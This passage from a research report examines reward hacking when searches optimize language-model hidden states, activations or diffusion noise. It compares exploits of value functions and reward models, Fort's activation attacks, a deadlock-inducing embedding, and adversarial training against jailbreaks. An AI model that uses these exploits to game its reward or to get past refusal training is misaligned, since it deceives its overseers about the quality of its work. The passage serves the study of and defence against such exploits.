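The search now has two proxies between it and true quality. If q(y) is the true quality of the text y that comes from state h, on the same scale as the reward, then

V(h) − q(y) = [ V(h) − r(y) ] + [ r(y) − q(y) ]

The first bracket is the value function's error in predicting the reward model's score, and the second is the reward model's own error. Every search in this report can exploit the second. A search can also raise V by increasing only the first, which changes neither the reward nor the quality of the text. Under the definition used here, the resulting hidden state is an exploit of the value function, even if the reward model would score the text correctly.

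The value function learns only from states that the unedited generator produces, so its training does little to correct its estimates once an edit moves the state away from these. *Pref-CTRL* adds two terms to the training loss. One trains the value function to score the end of a preferred response higher than the end of a rejected one. The other aims to prevent overoptimization by keeping the value function's estimate for the generator's own response close to its estimate for the preferred response. Both terms still use unedited states, so neither corrects the value function's estimates for the states reached by following its gradient.

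If this kind of search did find exploits, it would take little compute. With 100 gradient steps per token, a 256-token response requires 25,600 evaluations of the value function and none of the reward model. The value function has about 34 million parameters. Even if we count each backward pass as two forward passes, all those steps take less arithmetic than UltraRM needs to score one response of that length.

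RE-Control's reward evaluations take place during training. If each of its 349,000 training prompts needed one scored response, best-of-1024 would exceed that total number of reward evaluations after about 341 new prompts.

### Does climbing the value function improve the text?

*Pref-CTRL* reports both UltraRM's reward and the verdicts of three language-model judges, which compared each response with the one people preferred in the dataset. The next table gives the results for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. It includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the generator on pairs of responses without a reward model.

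| Method | UltraRM reward | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT-5.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −5.591 | 85.1% | 89.0% | 81.2% |
| RE-Control | −5.408 | 81.9% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| Pref-CTRL, ranking term only | −5.358 | 80.7% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| Pref-CTRL, both terms | −5.288 | 82.9% | 85.6% | 74.6% |

RE-Control got a higher UltraRM score than DPO, but all three judges preferred DPO, by 3 to 8 points. We would expect this if the value function had learned some of UltraRM's errors and the search had exploited them. It could also mean UltraRM and the judges reward different qualities. *Pref-CTRL* tested four combinations of generator and dataset, and the pattern is this clear in only one of them.

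Adding only the ranking term raised the reward slightly and lowered all three win rates. *Pref-CTRL* attributes such drops to overoptimization and reward hacking. But the drops amount to only 9 to 29 prompts out of 1,000, and adding both terms raised the reward and all the win rates. The results don't include the unedited generator, so we can't tell how much any of these edits improved on its ordinary answers.

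Varying the number of steps gives the best hint that the search exploits the value function. With the Hermes-3 generator on HH-RLHF, UltraRM's reward was highest at 100 steps and fell when the search continued. Further ascent should normally keep raising the value function's estimate, so after 100 steps the estimate probably rose while UltraRM's reward fell. But *Pref-CTRL* doesn't report the value function's estimates, and the gradient steps may have overshot instead. It also doesn't report win rates for the longer searches.

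Learning the edit itself is one way to avoid the second proxy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, train small modules on preference pairs to change hidden states at a few chosen places. This method does no optimization while the model writes its answer, so the user cannot push the edit too far by running more steps.

### Why did RE-Control score so low?

In tests by Kanai and colleagues on SHP with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM, RE-Control's average reward was −9.28, compared with −2.38 for best-of-1024 and −1.39 for AISP. Either the search failed to raise the value function's estimate, or it raised the estimate by exploiting errors in the value function, which didn't improve UltraRM's score.

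RE-Control seems to have barely changed the output. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.172 nats, below the maximum for best-of-2 (0.193 nats). A change that small can't raise the reward much, so −9.28 is probably close to the generator's score without RE-Control, which Kanai and colleagues don't report.

But small changes in the output do not rule out large changes in the value function's estimate. The value function uses all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, while the next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An edit that barely affects those differences could raise the estimate a lot and leave the text unchanged. Such an edit would exploit the value function, and no measurement of the text would reveal it. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need the value function's estimates before and after the edits.

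In other settings, RE-Control clearly moved the hidden states too far. The next table gives its results on HH-RLHF with a value function learned from Eurus. Diversity measures how rarely a response repeats phrases of two to four tokens, and relevance measures how similar the response is to the prompt.

| Generator | Diversity, best-of-1024 | Diversity, RE-Control | Relevance, best-of-1024 | Relevance, RE-Control |
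|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.702 | 0.282 | 0.646 | 0.084 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.874 | 0.072 | 0.629 | 0.031 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.710 | 0.00003 | 0.658 | 0.025 |

Gemma's score is about what a 128-token response would get if it repeated one four-token phrase throughout. UltraRM scored the text from all three generators below −10, so this was not a successful attack on the reward model that judged the result. The search may have followed the value function into states where its estimates were wrong. Steps that were too large could have the same effect. Eurus gives scores on a different scale from UltraRM, and a value function trained on larger scores has steeper gradients, so the same step size would push the state farther. The difference in scale can't be the whole explanation, because RE-Control's text on SHP stayed varied with the same reward model.

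RE-Control's score also depends on the setup. With Vicuna-7B and UltraRM on SHP, it averaged −5.67 in the tests by Kanai and colleagues but −2.65 in those of *Pref-CTRL*. The two groups sampled different prompts and allowed responses of different lengths. Kanai and colleagues tuned the value function's learning rate but otherwise kept the settings from RE-Control's code, so the score of −9.28 is weak evidence about what well-tuned gradient ascent on hidden states can do.

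### Editing the start of a solution

Mathematics problems make exploits easier to recognize, because a program can check the final answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, introduced LatentSeek, which searches over the hidden states behind the first part of a solution, typically the first 20% of its tokens. The program decodes those states into tokens, lets the generator finish the solution, and scores the result. If the score is too low, it updates each state z_t and tries again, up to ten times:

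z_t ← z_t + η R ∇ log p(x_t | z_t)

Here x_t is the token that the state produced and R is the score, which runs from −1 to 0. The gradient passes through the generator's output layer, not through the reward model. Because R is never positive, each update makes the current tokens less likely, and the worse the score, the stronger the effect. This moves the search away from a poor solution but doesn't show which tokens would score higher. Unlike RE-Control, LatentSeek therefore can't follow a gradient toward the scorer's errors.

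The generator normally scores its own solution by checking it in response to four prompts. Li and colleagues also tried a publicly available reward model for mathematics. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved when the generator had to answer in JSON, a structured data format.

| Generator | No search | Public reward model | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 65.2 | 61.2 | 80.2 |
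| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.3 | 28.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 66.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 76.8 | 83.7 |
| Average | 61.6 | 64.8 | 77.2 |

With the public reward model, two of the five generators solved fewer problems than without search. Qwen2-7B lost four percentage points, or about 53 of the 1,319 problems. This could be reward hacking, if the reward model scored the new wrong answers above the old correct ones. But Li and colleagues report only accuracy for these runs, not reward, so the search could also have abandoned correct solutions without finding anything that scored higher.

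In the plots for self-scoring, the reward rose during the search, while accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off, with some further gains at higher numbers of updates. This suggests real improvement, at least over a short search. Most problems needed few updates, with an average of 0.86 on GSM8K.

Some of the improvement on the JSON prompt probably came from fixing the format. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 68.1% of the same problems when it could answer in the usual mathematical notation, and LatentSeek added only 2.8 points in that case.

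Li and colleagues also replaced self-scoring with a perfect checker that compared each final answer with the correct one. Averaged over both prompts, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500. A search can't exploit a perfect checker, so these gaps measure the accuracy lost to self-scoring errors, which include rejecting good solutions as well as accepting bad ones.

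Best-of-10 with the same self-scoring averaged 66.7% on the JSON prompt, over ten points below LatentSeek. In this comparison, latent search made better use of an imperfect score than token search. Sampling may explain part of the difference. LatentSeek decoded greedily, but best-of-N needs varied samples, and the smallest generator often failed to produce a usable answer when sampled.

LatentSeek's solutions often read strangely even when the answer is right. One contains the phrase "down step two andLet", and many begin with fragments such as "thecy". Such text is unlike the ordinary solutions a reward model is trained on, which may be one reason the public model guided the search poorly. Li and colleagues warn that editing too many states can make the score unreliable. Their results fit this warning, since five of the six generators they tested did best when the search covered 20% of the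 solution or less.

### Selecting hidden states without changing them

A search can use hidden states to choose among responses without changing them. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that passes its hidden states through the same block of layers 32 times before it answers. They trained a small classifier to predict from these states whether the answer would be correct.

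The method samples N sets of hidden states, usually 20, and scores each with the classifier. It then picks one set by soft best-of-N, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the classifier's score. The generator produces every state normally, so the classifier never scores an edited one.

Selecting by hidden states improved true quality in these tests. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, for example from 32.6% to 38.5% on GSM8K, and increased steadily as N went from 1 to 20. With Llama-2-7B, where the classifier used hidden states from all layers, GSM8K accuracy rose from 22.3% to 38.9%.

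Du and colleagues warn that without a KL penalty, which is the limit as β approaches zero, the method could exploit the classifier's errors. The lowest β they tested was 0.001. At that value, a sample that scores 0.01 below the best is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked, so the method is almost the same as best-of-N. It still beat the unmodified model. However, with 20 samples the search can shift the output distribution by at most about 2 nats of KL divergence from the unmodified model, so this test put little pressure on the classifier.

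Some of the benchmarks also left little to exploit. On SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simple arithmetic problems, only 60 problems had both correct and incorrect answers among Huginn's 20 samples. For the other 940, choosing any of the samples gave the same result.

Their theoretical guarantee doesn't settle the question either. If the classifier's score is always within ε of the truth, using it gives an accuracy within √(4ε/β) of what a perfect classifier would give. With β = 0.1, the largest value they tested, ε would have to be 0.00025 or less to guarantee a loss of at most ten percentage points. A classifier that is sometimes confidently wrong can't meet that condition.

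### Leaving the region where the model can reason

*Latent-GRPO* (2026) trains a generator to reason in soft tokens. Each soft token is a weighted blend of the embeddings of the generator's most likely next tokens. The method uses the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier and adds random noise to each blend's weights so that the generator explores different solutions.

This exploration can push the soft tokens off what *Latent-GRPO* calls the latent manifold, the set of states from which the generator can continue sensibly. The generator then often writes chaotic text that never ends. Including these responses in the group's average reward would distort the training signal from the good ones, so Latent-GRPO ignores any response that reaches the length limit. It also starts from a generator that has already learned to reason in soft tokens.

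A second problem arises even when every sampled solution is correct. Suppose one solution begins by adding two numbers and another begins by multiplying them. A generator that writes ordinary tokens can learn both first steps because it samples only one of them each time, but a generator that uses soft tokens may learn a blend of the two, which need not lead to a correct solution. To avoid this, Latent-GRPO reinforces the first token of only one correct solution in each group.

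With these changes, the generator's accuracy on four easier benchmarks rose by 7.9 percentage points compared with its accuracy before reinforcement learning. On four harder benchmarks, the generator beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 4.3 points and used reasoning chains about a third as long.

The reward in these experiments came from checking the final answer, so it nearly matched true quality. Leaving the familiar region therefore led to instability rather than high scores for bad work, since a correctness check gives no reward for an endless response. A learned reward model can score bad text highly, as the Skywork model did with shuffled text.

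## How much stronger are attacks on activations than attacks on tokens?

An attacker who can edit a language model's activations has far more control over its output than one who can only choose its input tokens. In the clearest measurement, on small models in 2023, editing activations gave about 200 times as much control per position. Most of that difference arises because an activation vector has far more possible values than a token. A search for high reward may not need so many possible values, so the figure is a poor guide to how much faster searching activations would find exploits in a reward model than searching tokens.

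### Forcing a chosen text

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate. The targets were strings of random tokens, and an attack succeeded if greedy decoding produced the whole string. Fort edited the activations just after the embedding layer, where each input token has become a vector. The attack added a free vector at each of the first a positions and used 300 gradient steps to make the target string more likely. The longest string that it could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of positions:

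t_max = κa

Fort calls κ the attack multiplier. In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, κ was 24.2, so editing the activations at one position determined about 24 output tokens.

To attack the same model through its tokens, Fort replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token context. He worked one position at a time, trying all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary and keeping the best. Forcing one output token took about 12 replacements, and forcing four took about 33. The average multiplier was 0.12, or roughly eight input tokens for each output token.

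The activation attack also used far fewer evaluations. It fixed 24 tokens in 300 gradient steps, while trying every token at 12 positions takes about 600,000 evaluations and fixes one. But Fort's token search didn't use gradients, and a gradient-guided search would need far fewer trials. The experiment therefore shows how much control each kind of access allows, but is only weak evidence about their relative speed at equal budgets.

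In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on larger models. They placed one trainable vector before a text and optimized it until the frozen model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random dictionary words. *Memory Tokens* (2025) likewise found that a single learned embedding can make an unchanged model write out an exact text.

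The next table compares Fort's results for random tokens with those of Kuratov and colleagues for random words.

| Model | Numbers in one vector | Random tokens forced | Random-word tokens reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | – |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | – | 792 |

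### Control per bit

Fort explains the gap between the two attacks by counting bits. In Pythia-70M, an activation vector holds 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Choosing one token out of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits. Dividing the bits that the attacker controls by the bits of output that they fix gives what Fort calls the attack resistance:

activations: 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6) ≈ 21.7

tokens: 15.6 / (0.12 × 15.6) ≈ 8.3

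An activation vector has 525 times as many bits as a token but determines only about 200 times as much output, so the token attack was 2.6 times as effective per bit. Fort attributes this to training, in which the model learned to predict text from tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors.

This lead is too small to rely on. Fort combined three estimates of the token multiplier in a way that seems to favor the least precise ones. The usual weighting would give about 0.09 and cut the lead to a factor of two. Also, the computer stores each number in 16 bits, but the least significant bits may not affect the output. If only about six of them mattered, the two attacks would be equally strong.

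Another of Fort's experiments supports the idea that activations are stronger because they offer more room. On Pythia-1.4B, Fort let the attack change only a random fraction f of the numbers in each vector, or made one edit force n different texts after n different contexts. The length of the forced text followed

t_max = κfa / n

Halving the numbers available therefore roughly halved the text, as we would expect if each number contributes about the same amount of control.

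The multiplier depends on more than the width of the vector. Pythia-2.8B has wider vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a smaller multiplier. Phi-1, a Microsoft model with vectors as wide as Pythia-1.4B's, has a multiplier of only 43. Kuratov and colleagues found that newer models use more of the vector's capacity. Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted 623 more random-word tokens with the vector than without it, about 16% of the 3,860 that the vector's bits could specify. For Pythia-1.4B, the share was about 7%.

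By Fort's measure, 16% corresponds to about six input bits per output bit, which is better than the token attack on Pythia-70M. The comparison is biased in the vector's favor, because pieces of dictionary words are easier to predict than random tokens. Still, the small per-bit advantage of token attacks may not hold in larger models.

### From forced text to high reward

The number of bits in a token also puts a hard limit on token attacks in this kind of test. An attacker who controls one input token can choose among at most 50,304 outputs, so they can't reliably force more than one random token, however good the search is. Searching for high reward is easier because any text that scores well will do. Best-of-1024 sampling provides only 10 bits of selection, while 100 free tokens provide more than 1,500.

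Token searches have had enough freedom to fool reward models, as Tiwari and colleagues showed with an optimized string and Zhang and colleagues showed with gibberish. The extra freedom in activations should matter most when a search can change only a few positions. Tiwari and colleagues' results fit this, since they found that one free vector raised the reward far more than one real token.

Fort's test also has no counterpart to true quality. A successful attack makes the model output a string of random tokens, which a reward model might score very badly. Fort set no limit on the size of the edits and did not measure how far the edited activations lay from ordinary ones, so we can't convert the multiplier into reward gained per nat of KL divergence. The result does show that gradient-based search can find vectors that control a model precisely even though no token produces them. Latent exploits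 require such vectors to be findable, but the result doesn't show how soon a search would find an exploit.

### Training on continuous attacks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers search for inputs that get past this training. Research on defending against them offers a better comparison of costs. In adversarial training, the program repeatedly finds the change δ to an input x that does the most damage to the current model, then updates the model's weights θ to give the right response y anyway:

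min_θ E[ max_δ L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here L is the loss, which is large when the response is bad. Finding δ is slow if it must be a string of real tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead made δ a small change to the prompt's embeddings. Each attack took 10 forward and 10 backward passes, while an earlier token-search method took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes.

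That is 128.5 times fewer passes, or about 86 times less compute if a backward pass counts as two forward passes. The reported timings show a similar gap, at 0.05 seconds per training example against 6.1. Over a whole training run, one of the paper's two methods used 299 times fewer passes.

These ratios compare the usual budgets of the two attacks, not the budgets each needs to do equal damage. The ratio of total costs can also be much smaller. *MixAT* (2025) puts the cost of training Zephyr-7B at $192 with the token attack and $20 with the embedding attack.

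Latent adversarial training applies δ to the hidden states instead of the embeddings. Casper and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2024, and Sheshadri and colleagues developed a version whose attack pushes the model toward a specific bad response. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a setup that perturbs the embeddings and the hidden states at three later layers, takes 16 gradient steps, and keeps the perturbation's length below 6. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses the same approach to make a model reject statements that express undesirable traits.

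Training on continuous attacks protects against some token attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it made every model they trained more resistant on average, while the same fine-tuning without attacks brought no gain. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under token attack, but their p-value implies they compared only four models.

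*MixAT* tests a wider range of attacks on 40 harmful requests. The next table shows the percentage of requests for which each kind of attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

| Attacks used in training | Optimized token strings | Reworded requests | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 / 70.0 | 67.5 / 82.5 | 90.0 / 100 |
| Embeddings | 7.5 / 5.0 | 70.0 / 72.5 | 82.5 / 92.5 |
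| Hidden states | 17.5 / 27.5 | 37.5 / 42.5 | 67.5 / 75.0 |
| Rewording combined with embeddings | 22.5 / 5.0 | 2.5 / 7.5 | 25.0 / 15.0 |

Training on embedding attacks stopped most of the optimized strings but hardly any of the reworded requests. Training on hidden states gave more balanced protection. A version of Llama-3-8B released by that method's developers did better than the one in the table, though at least one attack succeeded against it on 40% of requests. *MixAT* introduces the method that gave the best results, which rewords the requests first and then perturbs their embeddings.

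Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain why attacks in ordinary language still work after adversarial training. A continuous attack searches near the training prompts, but a request in the past tense or in another language can be normal text and still lie outside that region. They used a diffusion language model to write varied prompts, kept 1,600 that worked well as attacks, and applied embedding attacks to those. They report much greater robustness than with earlier methods.

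Reward models also make errors on both strange inputs and ordinary text. If the pattern carries over, training a reward model on latent attacks would mainly reduce its errors on strange inputs.

### Adversarial training of reward models

Researchers do not seem to have tried latent adversarial training on reward models, but they have done adversarial training with whole texts. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) paired each exploit written by their Adv-RM attacker with an ordinary response and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded, and a generator could train against the new reward model for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

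Their results also show how much token search improves when it targets exploits directly. In a simulated test on 128 prompts, the attacker fooled the original reward model on every prompt, while a generator simply trained for three times the best number of steps fooled it on 7.6%. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also uses sampled text, training the reward model to give lower scores to a policy that selects high-scoring responses.

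Some defenses use a reward model's hidden states to detect exploits, not to search for them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an auditor to recognize exploits from those states, but the auditor learns from an attacker that writes text.

*HARVE* (2026) edits the weights w that turn the final hidden state into a score. It uses pairs of good and hacked responses to find directions associated with reward hacking, then removes the part of w that lies along them. In the two-number example, this would set the weight on h2 to zero. The edit improved robustness across eight reward models. However, it can only remove directions found from the example pairs, and a latent search might follow others.

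*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds random noise to a reward model's input embeddings to test whether small accidental changes alter its ranking of responses. A gradient-based attack would search for the worst change of a given size, which random noise in thousands of dimensions is very unlikely to produce.

### Rounding an optimized vector to a token

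An exploit that exists only as a vector can't be used against a reward model that accepts only text. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a vector's effect remains when a real token replaces it. They optimized one input embedding to stop a reasoning model based on Llama-8B from finishing its answers. On 50 GSM8K problems, the share of responses that ran to the 4,000-token limit rose from 2% to 100%. When they replaced the embedding with that of the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before the optimization.

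They tried several remedies, but none worked. They added noise during the search, which should favor solutions that tolerate small changes. The search converged even with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but rounding still destroyed the effect. They then rounded the embedding every 300 steps and resumed the search, but the loss jumped each time and the jumps did not shrink. Measuring distance in other ways did not help either.

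The loss of effect is less surprising given how much more information an embedding can hold than a token. An embedding of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while a choice among Llama's 128,256 tokens holds about 17 bits. There may be no single token with the effect the researchers wanted.

This is one experiment with an unusual goal, and rounding to the nearest token is a crude way to turn a vector into text. Tiwari and colleagues lost little reward with their gradual method, which optimized many positions, and LatentSeek avoids a final drop by scoring decoded text at every update. The discretization gap is therefore probably largest when a search optimizes few positions and scores only the continuous version.

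### Optimized vectors that keep their meaning

A vector found by following the gradient can still have a meaningful effect inside a model. *Dreaming Vectors*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, tests this with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. The author started from random noise and followed the gradient until the oracle gave a chosen answer with more than 99% probability. In one case, the question was what group of animals the model was thinking about, and the chosen answer was "Bird".

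When asked for five animals, Gemma 2 9B normally listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the vector added to its activations, it listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. Gradient ascent on a learned score had found a real improvement, in that the concept the oracle reported also changed what Gemma wrote.

This worked about 40% of the time, by the author's rough estimate. A vector for "the user is a man" had the intended effect only when the author subtracted it, and another vector for the same idea also made Gemma answer in Dutch. The oracle is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, so the test doesn't show that such vectors would work in an unrelated model. The author also never converted the vectors into tokens, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence on rounding.

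The author then deliberately searched for an exploit by penalizing any vector that changed Gemma's final layer on neutral prompts. In the bird example, the search found a vector that worked just as well on the oracle, but Gemma listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. The average squared change at the final layer was 1.5, compared with 52 for the first vector. The pattern held in all three attempts.

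For birds, the oracle gave equally high scores to a vector that worked and one that did nothing. The plain gradient search found the one that worked. It may have found exploits for other concepts, since most of its vectors had no clear effect, but the post doesn't separate vectors that exploited the oracle from those that made Gemma incoherent.

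## What happens in image and video generators, where rewards are often optimized by gradient?

Image and video generators have no tokens, so any reward gradient search gains inside the generator carries over to the finished picture. In published tests, gradient search raised rewards with far fewer evaluations than sampling, and some outputs were visibly worse within 15 to 50 steps. It is harder to tell whether sampling would have done less damage for the same reward, because most comparisons report only the reward each method optimized.

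### Optimizing the noise

A diffusion model turns a grid of random Gaussian numbers into an image. At each of about 50 steps, a neural network estimates the noise in the grid and removes some of it, using the text prompt as a guide. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, the grid is a compressed version of the image called a latent, and a decoder network turns the finished latent into pixels. All these operations are differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change to any number in the starting noise would affect the reward.

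Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, studied a search that works this way, called direct noise optimization (DNO). If M(z) is the image that the generator makes from noise z, each step is

z ← z + η ∇ r(M(z))

The gradient passes back through the reward model and every denoising step. Some samplers also add fresh noise at each step, and DNO can optimize that too. This gives the search about 50 times as many numbers to adjust, and the reward rises faster.

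In one test the prompt was "black duck" and the reward was the average brightness of the pixels. After about 20 steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white. Brightness rose but the image no longer matched the prompt, so this was an exploit, even though the reward was a simple formula with no learned errors.

Tang and colleagues trace such failures to noise that a Gaussian would almost never produce. The network didn't train on noise like that, so its output may no longer look like a normal image. In the two-number example, adding the log-probability of the state to the objective kept the search among likely states. Adding this term works poorly in many dimensions. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16,384 numbers, and the length of a sampled noise vector is almost always between 125 and 131. Yet the vector with the highest probability density is all zeros, and when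 the researchers generated an image from it, the image contained nothing recognizable.

They instead penalize noise that fails two statistical tests. The program splits z into m short pieces, usually of k = 2 numbers each, and checks that the pieces average close to zero and that their covariance is close to the identity matrix. If M₁ is the length of the average piece, the chance of an average at least that long is at most

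p₁ = min( 1, 2 exp(−m M₁² / 2k) )

(The printed formula has a maximum instead of a minimum, which would never fall below 1.) A similar bound, p₂, covers the covariance. The search then maximizes

r(M(z)) + γ E[ log p₁ + log p₂ ]

where the average is over random reorderings of the numbers in z. In the brightness tests, the penalty slowed the search slightly, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout.

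The penalty is large for some departures from the original noise distribution and almost zero for others. Suppose a search adds 0.05 to every number in the starting noise. If the whole distribution shifts this way, the KL divergence is about 20 nats. p₁ falls to about 0.00007, and the penalty is large. If the search instead adds 0.05 to half the numbers and subtracts it from the other half, in a fixed scattered pattern, the KL divergence is the same. But the average stays near zero and the variance rises by only 0.25%, so there is almost no penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't limit KL divergence. Tang and colleagues treat exploits that look like ordinary images as a separate problem, which the penalty isn't meant to solve.

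### Learned rewards and the time they take

Tang and colleagues also optimized three reward models trained on human judgments. Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive an image is, while HPS v2 and PickScore predict which image people would prefer for a given prompt. The next table gives the results for Stable Diffusion v1.5, with the penalty switched on for DNO. Each column comes from separate runs that optimized that column's reward.

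| Method | Time per prompt | Aesthetic Score | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Best-of-N | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| DNO | 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| DNO | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |

DNO achieved higher rewards in three minutes than best-of-N did in ten. At two seconds per image, best-of-N had time for about 300 images. A DNO step takes roughly four times as much compute as generating an image, because it includes a backward pass and repeats the forward pass to save memory. DNO therefore had time for only about 20 steps. By this estimate, it used less than a tenth as many reward evaluations as best-of-N and less than a third of the compute.

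The researchers checked each run for exploits by scoring its outputs on the two rewards it had not optimized. When DNO optimized Aesthetic Score without the penalty, both held-out rewards fell, so part of the gain was probably false. With the penalty, neither fell, and Aesthetic Score rose about as fast as before. This is good evidence that regularization can remove exploits without slowing optimization much. But the study reports no held-out scores for best-of-N, so we can't tell whether sampling would have avoided the problem without a penalty.

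DNO also has versions that estimate the reward's gradient from scores alone. They took many more steps to raise Aesthetic Score than DNO with the true gradient. However, they used a learning rate ten times smaller, because larger steps could make the search diverge. The difference in step counts therefore overstates how much the true gradient helps.

One of these versions added random noise to the finished pixels and measured how the score changed. It did poorly on Aesthetic Score, apparently because the reward model gives uninformative scores to noisy images. Changing the starting noise instead worked much better, because the reward model then scored only images from the generator. A reward model's errors on unusual inputs can therefore also hinder a search.

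### Searching the noise without gradients

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) divides noise optimization into methods that use gradients, such as DNO, and methods that don't. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents SES, a method that doesn't use gradients. SES splits the starting noise into fine detail and coarse patterns, which largely determine the layout of the image. It searches only the coarse patterns, which reduces the number of values to search by a factor of 256.

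In each round, SES samples ten candidates, generates an image from each and scores the image. It then moves the center and spread of its sampling distribution toward those of the five best candidates so far, much as AISP does with pre-logits.

The reason for searching only coarse patterns is that fine ones have less effect on the image. Ye and colleagues derive an approximate rule in which the effect of a change in the noise is proportional to

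ω^(−β/2)

where ω is the spatial frequency of the change, so a higher ω means finer detail. They measured β at about 1.29 for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Doubling the frequency therefore reduces the effect by about 36%.

The next table compares methods on SDXL, each with 200 reward evaluations per prompt. Each row comes from separate runs that optimized the reward named in that row. CLIP Score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and ImageReward is another model of human preferences. The local search repeatedly samples noise near the best candidate.

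| Optimized reward | Untouched model | Best-of-200 | Local search | SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Score | 32.07 | 43.30 | 41.30 | 43.53 |
| PickScore | 21.16 | 23.77 | 22.98 | 23.97 |
| HPS v2 | 27.34 | 30.86 | 30.55 | 31.45 |
| ImageReward | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.21 | 6.55 |

SES gained 2% to 18% more reward than best-of-200. Its lead grew with larger budgets. Its Aesthetic Score kept rising up to 1,000 evaluations, while best-of-N leveled off after about 200.

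SES's advantage over sampling came from combining a small, influential set of values with a search that learns from earlier rounds. Searching a continuous space was not enough by itself. The local search scored below best-of-200 on every reward, and when SES searched all the noise instead of only the coarse patterns, its Aesthetic Score was 5.96, also below best-of-200.

### How quickly does DNO damage an image?

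Ye and colleagues left DNO out of their main comparisons because its image quality was unstable, but they show four examples of it optimizing PickScore on SDXL, with images and scores at every fifth step. The average score rose from 22.7 to 24.6 after five steps, 25.2 after ten and 26.0 after thirty.

Ten steps of DNO therefore gained about 2.5 points, almost as much as the 2.6 that best-of-200 gained over the untouched model. DNO used one-twentieth as many reward evaluations, and about a fifth of the compute if one step takes as much compute as generating four images. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose the four DNO examples to illustrate reward hacking, while best-of-200 ran on a full set of prompts. DNO's speed also depends on the settings. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, one minute of DNO raised PickScore by only 0.14.

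Ye and colleagues report that DNO adds unnatural patterns to fine textures as the steps increase, and that the image eventually collapses. They don't say at which step the damage becomes visible, and they give no held-out scores for the four examples. The examples therefore show that the gradient raises the reward quickly, but not exactly when it starts to exploit the reward model.

The SES paper scored the images from each run with the four rewards that the run had not optimized. SES generally beat the other methods on these rewards too, which suggests real improvement. However, CLIP Score, PickScore and Aesthetic Score all build on the same image model, CLIP, so they may share errors. An image that exploits one could also score well on the others.

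Ye and colleagues argue that SES resists reward hacking because it can't change the fine detail where DNO finds its exploits. This fits poorly with their finding that fine detail in the starting noise has little effect on the image. One possible explanation is that DNO can also change the noise added at later steps, when fewer steps remain to smooth it out. Even so, freezing fine detail can't prevent every exploit. Brightening a whole picture is a coarse change, so SES could probably turn a black duck white as well.

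### Guidance, selection and matched budgets

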